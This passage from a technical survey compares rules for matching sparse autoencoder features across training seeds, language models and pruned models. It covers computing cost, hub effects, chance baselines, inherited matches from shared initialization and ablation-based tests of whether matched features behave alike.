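|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 18.7% | 11.4% |
| Sinkhorn, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 19.4% | 12.9% |
| Sinkhorn, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 18.0% | 7.5% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little. But the drop from 12.9% to 7.5% suggests the choice of $\varepsilon$ can matter more than whether the matching is one-to-one or soft.

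### Computing cost

Every matching rule starts from the same matrix of similarities. The table below gives the computation each rule needs beyond that matrix for two dictionaries of $n$ features each, and how much that computation grows when $n$ rises from 32,768 to 131,072. The complexity orders for the Hungarian algorithm and Sinkhorn come from Dao and colleagues, and the order for exact soft matching comes from Khosla and Williams.

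| Rule | Order of the number of steps | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours | $n^2$ | 16 times |
| Greedy matching, by sorting all pairs | $n^2 \log n$ | 18 times |
| Hungarian algorithm | $n^3$ | 64 times |
| Exact soft matching | $n^3 \log n$ | 73 times |
| Sinkhorn | $n^2$ per round | 16 times per round |

Memory can also be a limit. A standard Hungarian solver needs the full table, which takes about 69 gigabytes at 131,072 features and four bytes per entry. Mutual filtering can compute the table in blocks and store only the best partner found so far for each feature. Greedy matching needs only the pairs above the threshold, because it rejects the rest.

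Sinkhorn's approximation can save time with little loss of accuracy. *From Alignment to Assignment* (2021) compared it with the Hungarian algorithm on three database-matching tasks, and the two methods' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. The Hungarian algorithm took between 8 and 43 seconds, while Sinkhorn took about 6 seconds on a CPU and less than 2 on a GPU.

### Which rule for which question

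Nearest-neighbour matching with a suitable threshold can be enough to tell whether a feature is present in another dictionary, since it gave the right count in the four-feature example. With mutual filtering, a2 and a3 would appear to be missing. In a comparison of two models, these would be false new features, meaning old features that the researcher wrongly reports as new.

But nearest-neighbour matching can miss a new feature. If a4 were new and had a cosine of 0.75 with b1, it would pass a threshold of 0.7 and look like an old feature. A one-to-one rule would pair b1 with a1 and leave a4 with b4 at 0.20, which would show that a4 has no counterpart of its own. But the same rule would flag "green" and "blue" as new after a harmless split of "colour", so someone has to inspect the features it flags.

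Optimal assignment that allows features to stay unmatched suits finding a feature's correct partner when most concepts have one feature in each dictionary. Mutual filtering with a threshold is useful when a small set of more reliable pairs is enough. Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing the method by its purpose. They used one-to-one matching to keep explicit links between individual features, although a more flexible alignment that mixes features gave better search results.

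A score for comparing whole dictionaries must not automatically favour the larger one. In an example from Khosla and Williams, networks X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, while network Z contains copies of all six. Averaging each neuron's best match in Z gives both X and Y a perfect similarity of 1. One-to-one assignment also gives 1, because it leaves Z's three extra neurons out of the score. Soft matching gives 0.5, since half of Z has no counterpart in the smaller network.

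## How often matching rules disagree on SAE features

Two matching rules can disagree about whether a feature has a counterpart above the threshold, or about which counterpart it gets. Most published comparisons measure only whether a feature has a counterpart. The rules rarely disagree about features with a close counterpart when the SAEs differ only in seed. The choice of rule matters more between different language models, because many features share a counterpart.

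### Nearest neighbours and assigned partners across seeds

Paulo and Belrose used one-to-one assignment and found that two seeds shared 42% of features on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B. The shared fraction was essentially the same with nearest-neighbour matching.

They also compared each feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour with its cosine similarity to its assigned partner. The first is always at least as high as the second, and any gap is the similarity lost because each partner can be used only once. For the vast majority of features the two were equal, which means that the assigned partner was also the nearest neighbour. For the rest, the Hungarian algorithm had paired the nearest neighbour with another feature.

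Paulo and Belrose don't give a percentage for these disagreements or report k-occurrences, but their result limits the number of antihubs. The features that keep their nearest neighbours under one-to-one assignment must all have different ones. If 80% of features kept theirs, at most 20% of the other dictionary could be antihubs, compared with 37% for random neighbours. A few large hubs would still be possible, because the remaining 20% of a 32,768-feature dictionary is about 6,500 features, many of which could share a nearest neighbour.

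Some assigned partners have little in common, like the pair with a cosine of 0.10 described earlier. The Hungarian algorithm also paired a feature for articles and other common words in legal language with one for punctuation and short connecting words, at a cosine of 0.27. In a pair with a cosine of 0.75, both features responded to percent signs. Paulo and Belrose chose the low-similarity examples because the feature had a good explanation in one SAE and a poor one in the other, so these pairs are not typical. They show that an SAE can miss a feature that is easy to interpret.

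More seeds recover only some of the missing features. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

### Matched features and matched pairs

Gerasimov and colleagues give a more precise figure. They matched the features of their 96 GPT-2 SAEs, which have 16,384 features each, first by nearest neighbour with a threshold of 0.7 and then with the Hungarian algorithm. The "matched feature sets" from the two rules had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.978. IoU is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

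Their wording suggests that the sets contain the features that passed the threshold, rather than pairs of features. If so, the IoU is the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger one, because every feature that passes the threshold under one-to-one assignment also passes it under nearest-neighbour matching. One-to-one assignment would then reject 2.2% of the features that nearest-neighbour matching accepts. An average pair of runs has about 12,300 nearest-neighbour matches, so the rules would disagree on roughly 270 features.

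A high IoU for features doesn't show that the two rules give those features the same partners. In the four-feature example with a threshold of 0.5, both rules accept a1, a2 and a3, so the IoU for features is 1. But the rules produce five distinct pairs between them and share only a1–b1, so the IoU for pairs is 0.2. If the 0.978 figure did refer to pairs, only about 1% of the matched features would have different partners.

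*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares the partners chosen by two one-to-one matching rules, using 16,384-feature SAEs trained on different collections of text. Both rules start by linking every pair of features with a cosine of at least 0.7. Maximum matching then forms as many one-to-one pairs as the links allow. Exclusive matching keeps a link only if neither feature has any other link.

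Maximum matching paired 26% to 59% of the features, depending on the text collections, and exclusive matching paired 25% to 57%, so few matched features had a second candidate above the 0.7 threshold. In an exclusive pair, each feature is the other's only candidate above the threshold, so the two are mutual nearest neighbours and greedy matching would pair them too.

The small gap between the two rules is also evidence against hubs that pass the threshold. Exclusive matching would drop every link to a hub with several matches above 0.7, so the gap would have been wider if such hubs had matched many features. However, the study used text-embedding models with 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions. Dictionaries for smaller models could be more crowded, because they have fewer dimensions for a similar number of features.

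Within one model, the design of the SAE affects the results more than the matching rule does. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs. On the same GPT-2 layer, the share of stable features ranged from 50% to 81%, depending on the type of SAE and how many features were active per token. Replacing the matching rule changed the set of matched features by about 2%.

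### Unstable features and shared subspaces

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, about 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. Many unstable features respond to fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases such as "no longer". Unstable features also fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones.

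As a control, they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, so the stability in the trained model does not come from the SAE training procedure alone.

One explanation for unstable features is that different SAEs learn different bases of a shared subspace. A basis is a set of directions that together can describe every point in a space. The same space has many possible bases, so two SAEs could cover the same part of the activation space with different decoder vectors.

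A small example shows what this does to matching. Suppose one run covers a plane with two perpendicular decoder vectors, e1 and e2. Another run covers the same plane with f1 and f2, which are the same two vectors turned by 50 degrees. The cosines are:

| | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | 0.64 | −0.77 |
| e2 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both e1 and e2 with f1, while one-to-one assignment pairs e1 with f1 and e2 with f2. With a threshold of 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching accepts the match between e2 and f1, and one-to-one assignment accepts nothing. Neither rule is right, because the planes correspond but no single vector in the second run corresponds to e1 or e2.

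Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways, including by measuring effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors uses. Unstable features used 59–65% of the available dimensions, and stable features used about 80%. Part of this gap may arise because there are far fewer unstable features, and smaller sets of vectors tend to have a lower effective rank.

A comparison across seeds gives stronger evidence. The researchers found the main directions of the unstable features in one run, and these directions also described the unstable features in other runs well, even though the individual features rarely reappeared.

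Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial data set with known features. It had 32 dimensions and 100 features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 general features almost every time, but found the features from the plane again only about 25% of the time. This shows that a shared subspace is enough to produce unstable features, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

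If the explanation is right for many features, a better matching rule would not find their counterparts. Researchers would instead have to compare groups of features, or the subspaces they span.

### Agreement on a partner at moderate similarity

Paulo and Belrose matched encoder vectors and decoder vectors separately, and required both matchings to give a feature the same partner. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two matchings can still agree on a partner that is only moderately similar to the feature.

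They studied how much data an SAE needs. For each language model, they trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted the features for which both matchings chose the same partner, then how many of these also had both cosines above 0.7. These are the results for BatchTopK, a type of SAE that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens:

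| Model | Training tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Same partner and both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 million | 66.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 million | 84.7% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 million | 47.2% | 1.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 50 million | 69.4% | 14.9% |

For Gemma-2-2B with 5 million tokens, the matched features had an average decoder cosine of 0.454. At that cosine, only about 21% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. But in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best of tens of thousands of random candidates would have a cosine below 0.1, so the partner still stands out from unrelated features. Both matchings can therefore find the same partner easily, even when the two vectors mostly differ.

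For Qwen3-8B with 5 million tokens, the matchings agreed on a partner for 66% of the features, but only 34% of all features had an agreed partner with both cosines above 0.3.

Both matchings can also agree on a pair of features with different meanings. In one example from another type of SAE, both paired a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code. That pair's average cosine was between 0.4 and 0.6. In a pair with an average cosine above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

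Ghosh and colleagues also explain this gap mathematically. If the training objective has a unique best set of features and training reaches it, more data brings the two SAEs' features together, and the encoder and decoder matchings eventually agree. With limited data, however, agreement means only that the same partner was the best available choice in both matchings, however low the cosine.

The percentages may also be higher than they would be for independent runs. Two of the three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely by chance and suggests the SAEs started from the same seed. Either way, agreement between the two matchings cannot replace a similarity threshold.

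### Shared partners between different models

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan et al.) matches features between different models by pairing each feature of the smaller model with its most correlated feature in the larger one.

Many features shared the same partner. Across 55 pairs of layers from Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, removing many-to-one matches left between 16% and 63% of the feature pairs. Across 24 pairs of layers from Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, it left between 30% and 86%.

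Some features would share a partner even if matching were random. In the comparison of layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 1 of Pythia-160m, 26,578 pairs fell to 5,853. Randomly matching 26,578 features to 32,768 candidates would give about 18,200 different partners, and about 11,800 features would have a partner that no other feature shared. The observed 5,853 is well below both numbers.

For layer 12 of Gemma-1-2B and layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B, 4,214 pairs fell to 3,553. Random choice would give about 3,700 different partners and 3,260 features with their own partner, so this amount of sharing is close to chance. These baselines are rough because the study had already filtered the pairs and some features may never fire on the sample text, so the real number of candidates was smaller. With fewer candidates, random choice would produce more sharing.

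The study used singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) to measure how well the pairs matched as a group. SVCCA finds the linear combinations of the two sets of paired decoder vectors that correlate most strongly, then averages the correlations. A score near 1 means that the two sets are arranged similarly, even if one is rotated relative to the other.

Removing many-to-one pairs changed the SVCCA score only slightly for most layers. The effect was much larger for small groups of features about one subject, such as emotions or countries, where a few bad pairs have more weight. The researchers suggest that many-to-one pairs add noise because they collapse a varied group of features in one model into a single point in the other. This collapse lowers the SVCCA score even when several narrow features correctly match one broad feature, so a higher score after removing the pairs doesn't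 prove that they were wrong.

### Padding and punctuation

Features for padding and punctuation also produced bad pairs. Padding tokens only fill short texts up to a fixed length. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality* removed features if any of their five strongest activations fell on padding, punctuation, a space or a line break.

The clearest test compared two SAEs trained from different seeds on a small model of children's stories. When several features of one SAE could match the same feature of the other, the SVCCA score before filtering was 0.73 in one direction and 0.80 in the other. Removing features for full stops and padding raised it to 0.94 in both directions. In ten control runs, removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens instead left the score at 0.73. Removing many-to-one pairs also made little difference. The bad pairs in this test therefore came mainly from features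 for particular tokens, not from shared partners.

One possible explanation, according to the study, is that a model's activations at the end of a sentence can contain information about the earlier words. One feature might fire on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" because the sentence contains a name, while another might fire on the mark in "that cat ate!" because the sentence is about food. If both features are most active on punctuation, a method that compares activations token by token could pair them despite their different meanings.

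Padding can have an even stronger effect. Suppose 10% of the tokens are padding and two features both have an activation of 1 on all of them. Each feature also has an activation of 1 on its own 0.1% of the tokens, with no overlap. Their correlation is then 0.99, although they respond to completely different text. Features that fire on padding would all be highly correlated with each other, and one of them could become a hub. Leaving padding tokens out of the correlation would remove this kind of hub, but centring the decoder vectors would not, because the hub does not depend on their geometry.

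A follow-up study, *Semantic Convergence*, compared Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. It matched features by activation correlation, once with greedy one-to-one matching and once with shared partners allowed. The highest SVCCA score was 0.73 with one-to-one matching and 0.69 with shared partners, both between layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 19 of Gemma-2-9B. Across the middle layers, scores were 0.64–0.71 with one-to-one matching and 0.54–0.66 with shared partners. Random pairs scored below 0.04.

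The matching rule thus changed the scores somewhat but not the main finding that the middle layers of the two models are the most similar. However, a score for a whole layer can hide many individual errors, so it cannot be used to check whether a particular feature in the 2B model is matched to the right one in the 9B model.

### Where disagreements are most likely

Matching rules are most likely to disagree on features with no close counterpart. When Paulo and Belrose matched encoder and decoder vectors separately, features that got the same partner both times had an average cosine of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for features that got different partners. At 0.33, several candidates can be almost equally close.

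On Pythia-160M, two SAEs trained with different seeds shared a smaller fraction of their features as the dictionary grew, which left more features without a close counterpart and made their matches uncertain. The shared fraction also fell when more features were active per token, and rose with longer training. In all these tests, the average nearest-neighbour cosine was only slightly above the average cosine under one-to-one assignment, so the results don't show that the two rules diverge widely as dictionaries grow.

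Even more features lack a close counterpart when the SAEs are trained on different models. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compared SAEs with 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one based on Llama. About 11,000 features (8%) had a match with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the number to 27,000 (21%). Any rule that requires every feature to have a partner would have to accept a weak one for most of the rest.

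None of these comparisons shows which rule is right when two disagree, but testing what the paired features do in the model could help. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 benchmark that runs such tests on features from different seeds. It compares cosine matching with optimal transport by removing matched features and by substituting one feature in a pair for the other.

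## What shows that a match is real

Two matching rules can pick the same wrong partner, so a match needs evidence beyond the rule that chose it. The easiest test is a comparison with chance. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.021. The best of 16,384 random candidates would have a cosine of about 0.08, roughly four standard deviations above zero. The best of all 268 million pairs between two random dictionaries of that size would reach about 0.12.

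Chance alone therefore cannot give two directions a cosine above 0.7, but directions for different but related concepts can exceed it, as those for "blue" and "blue square" did. A cosine above the threshold is good evidence that two features are related, but much weaker evidence that they are the same.

### Measuring chance with rotations and permutations

The calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly, but real activations are not. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped activation vectors from layer 6 of Pythia-160M into clusters. The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36, and it fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. For the image model DINOv2, it fell from 0.30 to about zero. An ordinary SAE doesn't have to keep its decoder vectors near the mean activation, but a method with that constraint will produce high cosines between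 otherwise unrelated features.

Researchers can also measure the chance level directly by destroying the correspondence between two dictionaries and comparing them again. Lim and colleagues did this with a random rotation, which also rotates the dictionary's clusters and mean vector. A permutation leaves both dictionaries in place and pairs each feature with another feature's partner.

Each control misses one source of chance similarity. Suppose the mean vectors of both dictionaries have length 0.6 and point the same way, so that unrelated features have an average cosine of 0.36. Permuted pairs would keep this average, but a rotation would reduce it to about zero and so underestimate the similarity expected by chance. Permuted pairs leave out the search for the best of thousands of candidates, which a researcher can repeat after a rotation.

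A threshold based on chance is usually far below 0.7. Lim and colleagues tried one on SAEs with 256 active features per token. For each feature, they took the highest cosine with several other features chosen at random, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. The share of features that matched across seeds rose from 1–4% to 13–15%. The share was 66–84% in SAEs with 64 or 128 active features, so the strict threshold explained only a small part of the difference.

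### Crowded features recur more often

In that study, from November 2026, Lim and colleagues mainly aimed to predict which SAE features would reappear under another seed. They trained three SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, with the same billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. They called a feature stable if its nearest neighbour in both other dictionaries had a cosine of at least 0.7, and unstable if neither did. They left out features that matched in only one. With 64 active features per token, about 64% of all features were stable.

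They then computed six statistics for each feature using only its own SAE. Neighbour crowding is the mean cosine between a feature's decoder vector and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They measured how well each statistic predicts stability with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

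| Statistic | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 |
| Rise in reconstruction error after removing the feature | 0.802 |
| Average activation when the feature fires | 0.780 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 |
| How often the feature fires | 0.610 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 |
| All six together | 0.869 |

Crowded features were the stable ones, which surprised the researchers, who had expected every seed to find an isolated direction and directions in a crowded region to be free to rotate. Prediction does not depend on crowding, since the other five statistics reach 0.837 without it. Crowding was also the best single predictor for GPT-2, though with a lower AUROC of 0.698.

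Crowding and stability are both computed from decoder cosines, so crowding could have predicted stability because of geometry alone. If features in crowded parts of the sphere had close matches in any dictionary, crowding would also predict matches with a rotated one. No rotated pair reached the cosine threshold of 0.7, so Lim and colleagues labelled the pairs with the highest cosines as stable, in the same proportion as in the real data. Crowding predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.501, which is no better than chance.

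If both dictionaries have a crowded group of features in the same place, a feature could also match a neighbour of its true counterpart. Rotating one dictionary does not test for this error, because it moves the whole group away. The error could be common if different seeds reproduce only a shared subspace, which is the explanation Gerasimov and colleagues propose for unstable features.

Lim and colleagues tested the matches by correlating the activations of each stable feature with those of its match. The median correlation was 0.90. It was at most 0.03 when they instead used the second-best match, the feature's nearest neighbour in its own dictionary, or a random feature that fires equally often. The correlation with the match was 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of the features and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth. If hubs were attracting wrong matches, crowded regions would instead have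 shown high cosines and low correlations.

The evidence suggests that a correction such as CSLS, which penalises crowding, may demote sound matches. But it covers only features that had already passed 0.7 in both other dictionaries, so it doesn't show what happens to borderline matches in crowded regions. It also doesn't rule out the subspace explanation for the features that did not match.

### Matches inherited from a shared start

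Two SAEs with different seeds start from different random decoder vectors, but two with the same seed and dimensions start from identical dictionaries, in which every feature has a cosine of 1 with its counterpart. If two SAEs share a seed and dimensions, agreement between their features after training can come from the shared initialization or from what the SAEs learned.

Agreement between runs can be misleading, as shown by archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a remedy for instability. These SAEs build each decoder vector as a weighted average of fixed cluster centres of the activations. Every run starts with the same cluster centres as its decoder vectors, so the runs agree perfectly before training begins. When Brzozowski and Chung used random starts instead, independent runs converged more slowly than those of ordinary TopK SAEs. After 50 million tokens on Pythia-160M,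 the average cosine between nearest neighbours in two runs was about 0.65 for archetypal SAEs and about 0.83 for TopK SAEs.

Stability is agreement at the end of training. Only stabilisation, which is convergence from different starting points, is evidence that the data determine the features.

Two runs that start from the same decoder directions can produce matching features even if they learn nothing in common. Suppose each trained decoder vector has a cosine of $c$ with its starting direction, and training moves the two runs in unrelated directions. The trained vectors then have a cosine of about $c^2$ with each other, so the pair passes the 0.7 threshold if $c$ is above 0.84.

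Decoder vectors can stay close to their starting directions during training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstruction stopped improving early in training while its decoder vectors remained near their random starting directions. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) trained an SAE with 2,048 features on Pythia-160M, matched its starting and final dictionaries by one-to-one assignment, and found an average cosine of 0.895. Two such SAEs with the same start would have an expected cosine of about 0.80 with each other from their shared start alone.

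Yang's suggestion that training moves the decoder vectors very little fits the figure much better than Yang's other explanation, redundancy. Yang argues that a large dictionary offers every vector a close match, but the best of 2,048 random candidates in 768 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.13, so size alone doesn't provide close matches.

Longer training can remove most of the agreement that SAEs inherit from shared starting weights. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-70M using about 200 million activation vectors. Two of the runs shared their starting weights but received the data in different orders. At a cosine threshold of 0.9, their overlap fell to 0.30, while the overlap between runs with different seeds rose to 0.20. The runs with a shared start still had 50% more matches.

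Two runs with different seeds are not fully independent if both receive the data in the same order, as in the studies by Paulo and Belrose and by Lim and colleagues. Lim and colleagues expect that the shared order made features easier to match across their seeds. A shared seed also matters when tracking features across layers with Gemma Scope.

### Does pruning preserve features?

A shared start may explain much of a result on pruning, which shrinks a language model by setting many of its weights to zero. Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the original (dense) versions of three small models and on pruned versions, then counted mutual nearest neighbours with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. Between dense and lightly pruned models, the figure was mostly 50% to 80%.

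They conclude that the matches reflect what pruning does to the model, because the rates are 18 to 29 times higher than the rate across seeds. But they used seed 0 as the reference for all comparisons between dense and pruned models, which suggests that the two SAEs in each comparison started from the same dictionary. The SAEs compared across seeds started from different dictionaries. The higher rates could therefore come from preserved features, the shared start, or both. Matching a dense model's SAE with a pruned model's SAE from another seed would separate these causes, but they report no such control.

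The training settings make inheritance plausible. Each main SAE processed between 41 and 82 million activation vectors, at a learning rate of 0.00005. Lim and colleagues used a learning rate twenty times higher and trained on up to a billion tokens. In their runs, 15% of the features labelled stable or unstable were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. A match rate of 1% to 4% across seeds would be consistent with training not yet having moved the dictionaries far from their random starts.

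Inheritance could also explain the study's finding that rare features survive pruning best. After magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, took out 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys general features and spares specialised ones. But a feature that seldom fires also receives fewer training updates, so it may stay closer to the shared starting point. Gerasimov and colleagues found the reverse across different seeds, where unstable features fired less often than stable ones. We would expect this contrast if inheritance were the explanation, but it does not prove that it is.

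Some of the pruning results are safer. The match rate in Gemma 3 1B fell steeply as pruning became heavier:

| Weights removed | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 84% |
| 30% | 52% | 67% |
| 60% | 1% | 17% |

Wanda also accounts for the usual strength of each weight's input. If every SAE in this table had the same start, inheritance alone cannot explain why one pruning method scored higher than the other, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than any single survival rate.

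Another of their tests avoids matching. They applied an existing SAE, trained on dense Gemma 2 2B, to the activations of a pruned version. After Wanda removed 30% of the weights, the variance the SAE left unexplained rose only from 26.7% to 28.3%. This supports the view that light pruning preserves much of the activation structure, but it does not confirm that a particular share of features survived. In Gemma 3 1B, an SAE trained on the dense model left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained after Wanda removed half the weights, even though the pruned model could hardly predict text.

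### When decoders match but activations differ

Yang's experiment also shows why decoder cosines need checking against activations. The decoder vectors barely changed between the start and end of training, but the matched cosine for the features' activation patterns over 50,000 tokens was only 0.13 in a TopK SAE and about 0.67 in an SAE that penalises total activation. By the end of training, the TopK SAE's features fired on almost entirely different tokens. A researcher who compared only decoder vectors would have concluded that the features existed before training began.

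An activation check can also mislead if it reuses the information that produced the match. Yang measured how strongly each feature favours one part of speech, using the 100 tokens on which it is most active. Features' scores at step 46 of 20,000 barely correlated (0.03) with their scores at the end of training. When Yang instead matched early features with final ones by activation pattern, the correlation between matched features' scores was about 0.30. The matching created this agreement, because features with similar activation patterns tend to have similar part-of-speech scores. Matching on one set of texts and testing on another does not fully solve this, since a feature's activation pattern is similar in both. A fairer test uses a property that does not depend on activations, or a control that repeats the matching on an untrained SAE.

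Activations can also make a good match look bad. In a TopK SAE, a tiny change in an encoder output near the cut-off can switch a feature on or off. When Li set one feature to zero in five public pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers, the set of active features in the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases. Li also transferred attribution graphs, which estimate how features in one layer affect those in the next, from one seed to another. Much of what was lost in the transfer was on features just below the cut-off. Two corresponding features may therefore have nearly equal encoder outputs on a token while only one fires. Comparing the outputs before the cut-off is applied would show that they are close.

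### Removing a feature and its match

Two features can fire together and still affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (November 2026) tests this by removing a feature's contribution (ablation) and running the rest of the model. The study used two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and matched features across seeds by one-to-one assignment on the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors.

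Let $\delta_i$ be the change in the encoder's output after removing feature $i$, and $\delta_{\pi(i)}$ the change after removing its match in the other SAE. Summed over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen in training, the output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta_{\pi(i)}-\delta_i\|^2}{\sum \|\delta_i\|^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. For example, a match whose removal has exactly the right effect at half the strength only just passes. The study tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings, and also counted strong matches, those with both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7:

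| Setting | All pairs that pass | Strong matches | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 70% | 2,016 | 89% |

No match below the 0.7 threshold passed in these settings, but meeting the threshold was not sufficient. At layer 6 of DINOv2, a researcher who relied on it would have accepted 208 pairs in which removing one feature had a clearly different effect from removing the other.

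The controls make it unlikely that pairs pass by accident. No pair passed among the 9,600 with SAEs whose decoder vectors stayed random or the 4,608 with permuted partners. A third control moved the encoder vectors to different features within an SAE but left the decoder vectors in place. Each feature in this shuffled copy had a decoder cosine of 1 with its match, yet all 640 pairs failed.

A calculation at the layer where the feature is removed explains most of the outcomes. Let $c$ be the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' activations, and $r$ the ratio of their activation strengths. The relative squared difference between the two contributions is

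$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Even with the most favourable ratio, $r=c\rho$, this equals $1-c^2\rho^2$, which is 0.25 or lower only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore fails this test whatever its activation cosine. With a decoder cosine of 0.9, the activation cosine must be at least 0.96.

This test doesn't require running the later layers, and it was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule that used only encoder and decoder cosines was wrong for 57 to 86. Its decoder threshold, fitted on a separate setting, was 0.96, much stricter than the usual 0.7. The layer test was added after the main results were known, but it still made fewer errors than the cosine rule on new images and a new sample of features.

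A pair can agree at the layer and still disagree at the output, though such cases were rare. One pair had a layer difference of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and the disagreement persisted on a third set of images.

Feature splitting explains few of the failures. The study replaced the single match with up to eight features, or with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. The weighted sum raised the number of passing pairs at layer 6 only from 304 to 345. Among weaker matches, at most 11 pairs passed with the weighted sum in any setting. Most of these features had no functional equivalent in the other SAE, even when its features were combined.

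The study covers image encoders and SAEs trained on 4,000 images, so its pass rates may not hold for language models. Borobia and colleagues ran ablations on language models, but to test whether features with a close match after pruning matter more to the output. In dense Gemma 3 1B, removing a well-matched feature changed the output distribution by 0.695 on average, and removing a poorly matched one changed it by 0.696. Their procedure replaced the whole activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction, which left about 37% of the variance unexplained. This error affected both groups and probably hid most of the effect of removing a single feature. *Carrying Feature Ablations* avoids the problem by subtracting only the feature's own contribution.

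### Neighbour agreement between whole models

Researchers also use mutual neighbours to compare whole models, and this work handles chance better. The points here are inputs, such as images with their captions, rather than features. For each of $n$ items, a researcher lists its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and computes the share that appears in both lists. The mutual-neighbour score is the average of these shares over all items. If the models are unrelated, its expected value is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for $k=10$ and 1,024 items.

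Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calibrate such scores by permutation. They shuffle the items of one model many times, recompute the score, and take the value $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

The chance-corrected score is zero for any similarity that chance could easily produce and 1 for perfect agreement. Researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers. This selection raises the uncorrected score, especially for deeper models, which offer more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the selection for every shuffle.

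They applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models to test the claim that more capable models have more similar representations. When they measured similarity by mutual neighbours, its correlation with language performance stayed near 0.85 after calibration. When they used linear CKA, which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Most of CKA's apparent trend came from the size of the models.

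A nearest-neighbour match between features is also the best of many candidates, so the same method could calibrate it. A researcher would shuffle the texts for one model, recompute the activation correlations, and record each feature's highest correlation with any candidate. The shuffle should keep each text intact, because Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantee requires interchangeable samples, and neighbouring tokens are not interchangeable.

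Permutation has a weakness where hubs are concerned. Suppose two models have the same hubs but their neighbour lists otherwise have nothing in common. If the k-occurrences have a standard deviation of $v$ times their mean, the expected score is

$$\frac{k}{n}\,(1+v^2)$$

With $v=2$, this overlap is about 0.05 for 1,024 items, five times the chance level. Shuffling the items also breaks the correspondence between the hubs, so the calibration would count this overlap as real agreement. Comparing k-occurrences in the two models would show whether this effect matters.

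A score can also be far above chance without being specific. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept 1,024 queries and enlarged the collection, or gallery, in which DINOv2 and a language model searched for neighbours:

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| $k=10$ | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| $k=1$ | 0.058 | 0.001 |

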